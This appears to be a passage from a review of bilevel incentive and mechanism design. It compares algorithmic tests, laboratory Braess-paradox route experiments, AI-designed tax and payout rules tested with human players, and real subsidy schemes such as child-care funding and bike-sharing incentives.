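*Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* tests its algorithm on two simulated robots that move around a 6×6 grid and sometimes slip sideways. Each robot earns 10 for reaching its preferred goal and 8 for reaching a less desired one. The leader earns 10 if both robots reach less desired goals at the same time, and can promise each robot a payment at one of those goals. Every run starts with payments of 2, but the robots' initial behaviour differs.

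| Robots' initial behaviour | Final payments | Leader's reward | Reward minus 0.1 × payments | Reward minus payments in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to the initial payments | 1.62, 1.82 | 0.41 | 0.07 | −3.02 |
| Best for the leader | 3.23, 4.36 | 9.70 | 8.94 | 2.10 |
| Mixed: robot 1 likely to reach a less desired goal, robot 2 unlikely | 3.23, 0.51 | 2.12 | 1.75 | −1.62 |

In all three runs, the robots ended within 0.0003 of their highest possible combined return, so the results differ because the algorithm stops at different stationary points, not because it fails to find best responses. Starting from the robots' actual best responses gives the worst result, even though it is the natural choice. *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* sets the cost weight so that the leader bears only a tenth of the promised payments. At full cost, only the best run would be worth more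 than offering nothing (last column).

The auction tests of Ho and colleagues have better benchmarks, because economists know the highest possible revenue for some simple auctions. A neural network sets each bidder's chance of winning, and winners pay what they bid. With two bidders and one item, the learned auction earned 0.404 when both bidders' values were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the optimum is 0.417. When one bidder tended to value the item more, it earned 0.435, and the optimum is 0.453. For two items, no formula for the optimum is known. The learned auction earned 0.842, while a neural network designed for truthful auctions earned 0.878.

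The learned auctions earn 3% to 4% less than their benchmarks, and some of their revenue comes from the initial training. Before optimising revenue, Ho and colleagues train the network to imitate an ordinary first-price auction, which would earn 1/3 in the first case. The optimisation then achieves about 85% of the possible improvement over that auction. For single items, they also compare the bids with the known equilibrium.

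Ho and colleagues' method converged faster than an exact hypergradient method and a method that uses no derivatives. They criticise Deep Incentive Design for handling only two players with at most 16 actions each. The bidders in their experiments can choose any bid, but all the revenue figures are also for two bidders. They add more bidders only to measure computing time.

### Exact solvers

Exact solvers can provide a proven limit on how much better any other plan could be than the one they found. Basilico and colleagues compared two such solvers, SCIP and BARON, on games with an optimistic leader and mixed-strategy followers in the one-hour tests described earlier.

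The formulation greatly affected how large a game SCIP could solve. With the two more direct formulations, it solved random games with at most three actions per player. The third formulation replaces each product of probabilities with a new variable and requires these variables to sum to 1. With it, SCIP solved games with up to nine actions per player, and for games with up to 25 it showed that no plan was more than 15% better than the one it had found. BARON failed to find a usable plan in games with 20 or more actions.

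Adding followers makes the problem much harder unless the game is polymatrix, meaning players interact only in pairs. The table gives SCIP's average times for games with five actions per player.

| Players, including the leader | General games | Polymatrix games |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24 seconds | 0.24 seconds |
| 4 | 1,304 seconds | 4.8 seconds |
| 5 | Not solved | 7.5 seconds |
| 6 | Not solved | 10.3 seconds |

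In their earlier paper, Basilico and colleagues report gaps below 30% for polymatrix games with more than 45 actions per player.

The problem is easier when the leader picks one option from a list instead of randomizing over several. This case is also closer to the position of a planner choosing among a few subsidy schemes. Basilico and colleagues solved such games with up to 20 actions per player, or 50 in polymatrix games, by going through the options and ruling out unpromising ones.

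In random games small enough to check, the heuristic for a pessimistic leader achieved payoffs not far below the optimistic optimum. The true pessimistic optimum is at least as close to the optimistic one, so equilibrium selection seems to matter little in such games. This does not hold for games like the stag hunt, whose payoffs create a coordination problem.

### How the tests compare

| Study | Check on the equilibrium | Benchmark for the design | Limit on spending |
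|---|---|---|---|
| Thoma and colleagues | Separate exact solver | Local search only | Penalty |
| *Achieving Hierarchy-Free Approximation* | Comparison with exact gradient methods | Lower bound, if solved globally | Penalty |
| *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* | Robots' shortfall from their best return | None | Penalty |
| Ho and colleagues | Known equilibrium bids for single items | Known optimum for single items | None |
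| Basilico and colleagues | Exact constraint in the solver | Proven optimum or bound | None |

In every study, the leader knows how the followers' payoffs depend on their actions. Ho and colleagues' auctioneer knows the probability distribution of each bidder's value, but not the value itself. Only the road tests measure something close to social welfare, since they count everyone's travel time.

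No study imposes a hard budget. Thoma and colleagues leave hard constraints to future work and expect them to be straightforward to add. That seems right for a cap on promised payments, because the generator could scale down any contract that exceeds it. A cap on realised payments is harder, because the leader would have to estimate its spending from the predicted equilibrium. Prediction errors, which already reduce the gain from contracts, could then put the leader over budget.

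## Trials with people and records of real schemes

The equilibrium constraint is a prediction about how people will behave. If they don't play the equilibrium, or take a long time to reach it, a design that is optimal in the model may do badly in practice. Laboratory versions of the Braess network are a good test of this prediction because the equilibrium is bad for everyone, which gives players good reason to avoid it.

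### Route choices in the laboratory

Gisches and Rapoport (2010), in *Degrading network capacity may improve performance*, divided 180 students into ten groups of 18. In each round, every student chose a route between the same two points, and some links cost more the more students used them. The groups played 60 rounds on a network with two free connecting links, then 60 rounds without them. In equilibrium, everyone takes one of the two routes that the connecting links create, and each trip costs 240 units, compared with 190 without the links. Students received 290 units per round and kept what was left after travel, so the theory predicts that removing the links doubles their earnings from 50 to 100.

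In half the groups, students saw everyone's choices after each round. Students in the other groups learned only their own payoff and how many people had taken the same route. The table shows average earnings per round.

| Rounds | With links, full feedback | With links, own route only | Without links, full feedback | Without links, own route only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 62.5 | 67.0 | 89.1 | 90.9 |
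| 21–30 | 57.2 | 64.9 | 92.6 | 93.6 |
| 41–50 | 50.8 | 56.3 | 90.9 | 94.3 |
| 51–60 | 54.4 | 55.4 | 90.6 | 95.2 |
| Equilibrium | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |

When the links were open and students had full feedback, about 9 of the 18 took the new routes in the first round and nearly 16 did in the last, so they moved toward the bad equilibrium as they learned. Students with less feedback learned more slowly and earned 11% more over the 60 rounds.

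A planner who relied on the equilibrium would have been right to close the links, but would have overestimated the benefit. In equilibrium, closing them cuts travel costs by 21%. In the last ten rounds on each network, costs were 15% lower with the links closed when players had full feedback, and 17% lower when they did not. In the first ten rounds, they were only 11% to 12% lower, so a short-lived scheme would achieve about half the predicted saving.

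Students also varied widely around these averages. One never changed route on either network, while others switched almost every round. In the last ten rounds with the links open, students still chose routes that nobody uses in equilibrium 12% of the time with full feedback and 17% of the time without it. A designer who had promised payments due only when students departed from the predicted routes would pay nothing in equilibrium, but would still have been paying after 50 rounds here.

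Rapoport, Kugler and colleagues (2009), in *Choice of routes in congested traffic networks*, had already found that players on a simpler network converge to the equilibrium routes even though their earnings fall sharply. Gisches and Rapoport list several other experiments that found weaker but statistically significant support for the Braess paradox.

### Flows that keep fluctuating

Traffic flows may never become steady, even on simple networks. *Investigating and modeling day-to-day route choices based on laboratory experiments. Part II* (2023) describes 312 people in 17 groups who chose between two or three routes for 75 to 110 rounds. The flows kept oscillating even though participants saw complete results after every round.

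How much this costs depends on the size of the swings. In the two-road game of *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), the average travel time is

> 60 + 160(p − 1/2)²,

where p is the share of travellers on the first road. An even split gives 60. If the share alternates between 40% and 60%, it still averages 50%, but the average travel time rises to 61.6. If it alternates between 30% and 70%, the time is 66.4. A leader can therefore tolerate modest swings, but would miss the cost of large ones by looking only at average flows.

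In the 2026 paper, people and AI agents also responded in opposite ways to the same warning. A design tested on only one group may therefore fail with the other.

Wang and Lv (2025), in *Exploring Braess' paradox in pedestrian evacuation traffic*, had groups of 10 to 60 people walk through corridors laid out like the Braess network, with and without a connecting passage. They observed no paradox. They ran each condition only once, and the participants walked the network without the passage first, so they already knew its routes. More importantly, the equilibrium model they fitted to the walking times also predicts no paradox for groups of this size, so the result is consistent with the theory. An alternative model, in which people misjudge how long routes take, fitted the evacuation times slightly better (a typical error of 0.8 seconds instead of 0.9) but the route shares less well. It also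 wrongly predicted a paradox for groups of fewer than about 20.

Wang and Lv also argue that, in their equilibrium model, no choice of corridor dimensions in this layout could produce the paradox. But they overlook the route through both narrow corridors. Suppose the narrow corridors are 10 metres long and 0.4 metres wide, the wide ones are 100 metres long and 2 metres wide, and the passage is 10 metres long and 2 metres wide. With the fitted values, opening the passage raises the equilibrium time for 40 people from 37 to 43 seconds, so a building designer should not treat the argument as a guarantee.

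*Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information* (2020) questions whether laboratory results carry over to real roads, because experimenters give participants only one objective, low travel cost, and drivers may have others. The experiments show that people can learn a congestion equilibrium when they know the payoffs and repeat the same trip many times, but they provide less evidence about whether a planner can specify the right payoffs.

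### Taxes designed for simulated workers

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) trained a simulated government together with four simulated workers. The workers gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses, earning between 11.3 and 22.2 coins per house depending on their skill. The government sets a tax rate for each income bracket and shares the revenue equally among the workers. The government needs no outside money, but it can redistribute only part of what the workers choose to earn.

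The government maximises total income multiplied by an equality index, which is 1 if everyone has the same amount and 0 if one person has everything. If four people have 10, 20, 30 and 40 coins, the index is 2/3 and the score is 67. The government would prefer everyone to have 20 coins, for a score of 80, even though the total is smaller.

The simulated workers learned to maximise their own utility and were not models of human behaviour. Zheng, Trott and colleagues did not establish that the workers had reached an equilibrium, and consider it infeasible to compute one in such a complex game. In simulation, the learned taxes scored 16% higher than taxes set by a well-known formula from the economist Emmanuel Saez. A 2021 version of *The AI Economist* recovers the theoretically optimal tax in simple one-step economies, which supports the optimisation method but not the model of behaviour.

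Participants recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk then played a simplified game, without trading, for money in groups of four. They faced four tax rules in random order: no taxes, US federal rates, the Saez formula and one learned schedule. The researchers divided the income thresholds by three because people earned less than the simulated workers.

| Batch, after exclusions | Measure | Result for the learned schedule |
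|---|---|---|
| 58 participants, 51 episodes | Total income × equality | Similar to the Saez formula, significantly better than no taxes |
| 51 participants, 60 episodes | Utility, weighted towards people with fewer coins | Significantly better than all three alternatives |

The learned schedule therefore did no better than the Saez formula on the objective it was trained for, but did better on a different one. The trial used a fixed schedule, which had also performed about as well as the Saez formula in simulation. The 16% advantage came from a government that could change its rates from one period to the next, so the trial doesn't refute it.

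The researchers excluded 14 of the 125 episodes because total income was below 1,000 coins, often after connection problems or when someone did not take part properly. Taxes can also reduce income, so this rule might have removed some episodes in which the tax caused the low income.

Some people also blocked others from reaching resources or trapped them in corners, which the simulated workers did not do. The tax rules still ranked similarly with people and in simulation, so a leader may be able to choose well between a few policies using a model that is wrong about how people act. It is harder to predict how much income a policy will produce, and so how much money there will be to share out.

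### Maximising players and imitations of people

*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) directly compared the two ways of modelling followers. In its game, four players each decide how many of their coins to put into a shared fund. The fund grows by 60%, and the leader divides it among the players but cannot pay out more than it contains. One player has 10 coins every round, while the other three all have the same amount, between 2 and 10.

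Under an equal split, a player gets back only 0.4 coins for each coin contributed, so a selfish player contributes nothing. If payouts are proportional to contributions, the player gets back 1.6 coins for each coin, so a selfish player does best by contributing everything. As predicted, human players' contributions fell over ten rounds under the equal split, and the rich player's contributions rose under the proportional rule.

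A leader who only wanted the largest total payoff could use the proportional rule without elaborate optimisation. Koster and colleagues instead trained a neural network to set payouts that players would vote for. They first fitted simulated players to records of human play, then searched for the rule those players would prefer. The learned rule bases each player's payout largely on the share of their own coins they contribute, but returns almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half.

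New participants played under the learned rule and one alternative, then voted on which to use in a final paid game.

| Alternative | Voters | Share preferring the learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 776 | 66% |
| Proportional to coins contributed | 740 | 61% |
| Proportional to the share of coins contributed | 1,744 | 55% |
| Rule trained on players who maximise their own return | 736 | 57% |
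| Human referees, trained for about an hour | 244 | 62% |

(The first three rows add up to 3,260 voters, although the paper gives a sample of 2,508 for them. That figure probably leaves out the equal split.)

The fourth row is the most direct test of the equilibrium constraint. It compares two rules trained by the same method, except that one was trained on imitations of people and the other on players who learned to maximise their own return. When players had unequal numbers of coins, the second rule paid mainly the three poorer players. When people played under it, the rich players soon stopped contributing, which left less for everyone. When all players had 10 coins, the two rules were about equally popular, with 71 of 148 votes going to the one trained on imitations.

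The assumption that players maximise their own payoffs therefore did no visible harm when players were equal, but it misled the leader when it had to redistribute from one player to the others. However, the learned rule was only slightly better than a good simple rule. It had no reliable advantage over payouts proportional to the share each player contributed when coins were most unequally divided, winning 47% of the vote.

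### A learned rule against a simple rule

In a later experiment, the leader's budget depended on the followers' past behaviour. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem*, gave the leader a pool of 200 units to allocate among four players over 40 rounds. Players kept part of what they received and returned the rest, which grew by 40% before it was added to the pool. The pool could not exceed 200 units, and the game ended if it reached zero.

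The leader wants to maximise the total that players keep. If the leader hands out all 200 units and the players return 143, the pool is full again and the players keep 57. They can repeat this every round. If they keep everything, they get 200 once and nothing afterwards.

Koster and colleagues again trained the leader on imitations of human players, so their model of the followers predicts behaviour without requiring an equilibrium. In the first experiment, 640 people played in 160 groups, with 40 groups under each of four rules. The pool usually collapsed under equal allocations. When allocations were proportional to what each player had last returned, 60% of games lasted to the end, but never with all four players still taking part. Under this rule, a player who returned nothing received nothing in the next round and so could never return anything again.

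The learned rule excluded such players for only a few rounds and then made them a generous offer. Players kept about 150% more in total than under the proportional rule, the best of the other three, and their shares were more equal. These results closely matched the earlier ones with simulated players.

Koster and colleagues then studied the learned rule and wrote a simple one that resembles it. When the pool holds R units, a share w of it goes to the players equally and the rest in proportion to their last returns, where

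> w = (R/200)²².

The leader is strict until the pool has almost recovered. It splits only 10% of the pool equally at 180 units and 32% at 190, but all of it at 200.

| Comparison with people | Total kept by players | Inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Learned rule and simple rule | No significant difference | Lower under the simple rule |
| Retrained rule and simple rule, 80 groups each | Higher under the retrained rule | Lower under the simple rule |

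This is the most direct evidence on whether a numerical solution of the leader's problem beats a simple rule. The numerical solution clearly beat the simple rules the researchers started with. Understanding why it worked then led them to a one-line formula that did almost as well, and finding this formula was the main use of the optimisation.

Participants also judged the simple rule fairer and easier to understand. This may be partly because the instructions explained how the simple rule worked but gave only the aim of the learned one. A leader would face the same difference in practice, though, since a neural network's policy is hard to explain.

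In a final experiment, 80 groups played three games in a row. Total earnings rose from the first game to the third under the retrained rule and fell under the proportional one, so the retrained rule's advantage did not depend on players being inexperienced, at least over three games. All these games had small stakes and four players. In both Koster studies, the leader also had thousands of records of people playing nearly the same game, whereas a government introducing a new subsidy rarely has comparable data.

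### Evidence from outside the laboratory

Most evidence on the effects of real road changes is anecdotal. Wang and Lv note that congestion fell in the surrounding area when New York closed 42nd Street for Earth Day in 1990. Gisches and Rapoport mention major road improvements in central Stuttgart that failed to bring the expected benefits. Neither case isolates the effect of drivers changing routes, since some New Yorkers, for example, may have left their cars at home that day.

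Calibrated models can hold demand fixed, but their results are estimates. Wang and Lv applied their walking model to a shopping centre in Wuhan with up to 50,000 people inside and found no single passage whose closure would speed up an evacuation. This result extrapolates from groups of at most 60 people, and nobody has observed such an evacuation.

Public subsidies often pass through two levels of decision-makers. Wei, Arora and Solak (2024), in *Allocation of Funds in Bilevel Subsidy Welfare Programs*, model an agency that divides money among service organisations, which then decide how to invest it in local services. The agency cares about equity but may not know what other funds an organisation has. Suppose it has 10 million dollars for two similar regions and gives each 5 million. If the second region has 4 million from other sources, the regions end up with 5 and 9 million. If the agency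 knew this, it could give the first region 7 million and the second 3 million, so that both had 7 million.

Wei and colleagues applied their model to child care subsidies in Massachusetts. According to the University of New Hampshire's account of the research (2024), the approach could increase the programme's social impact while eliminating disparities. This counterfactual estimate relies on the assumption that the organisations respond as modelled, which the case study does not test by changing the allocations and observing the response.

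Bike-sharing operators can observe responses much faster. Singla, Santoni and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing Users for Balancing Bike Sharing Systems*, designed a system that pays riders to help keep bikes where they are needed, and learns what to offer as it runs. Suppose an operator can make 100 offers on a budget of 60. At a price of 1, 40 riders accept, leaving 20 unspent. At a price of 2, 70 would accept, but the money runs out after 30. At 1.2, 50 accept, which uses the whole budget. The operator does not know these acceptance rates in advance and must spend some of the budget learning them.

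Singla and colleagues first simulated the system with survey data, then deployed it through a smartphone app among customers of a public transport company. The app recorded what riders accepted for real money, rather than what they expected to do, as in the survey. The leader in this kind of scheme makes many small offers and sees the answer to each, so it can replace much of the model of the followers with direct observation. A planner who widens one road or sets one tax rate gets far fewer chances to learn.
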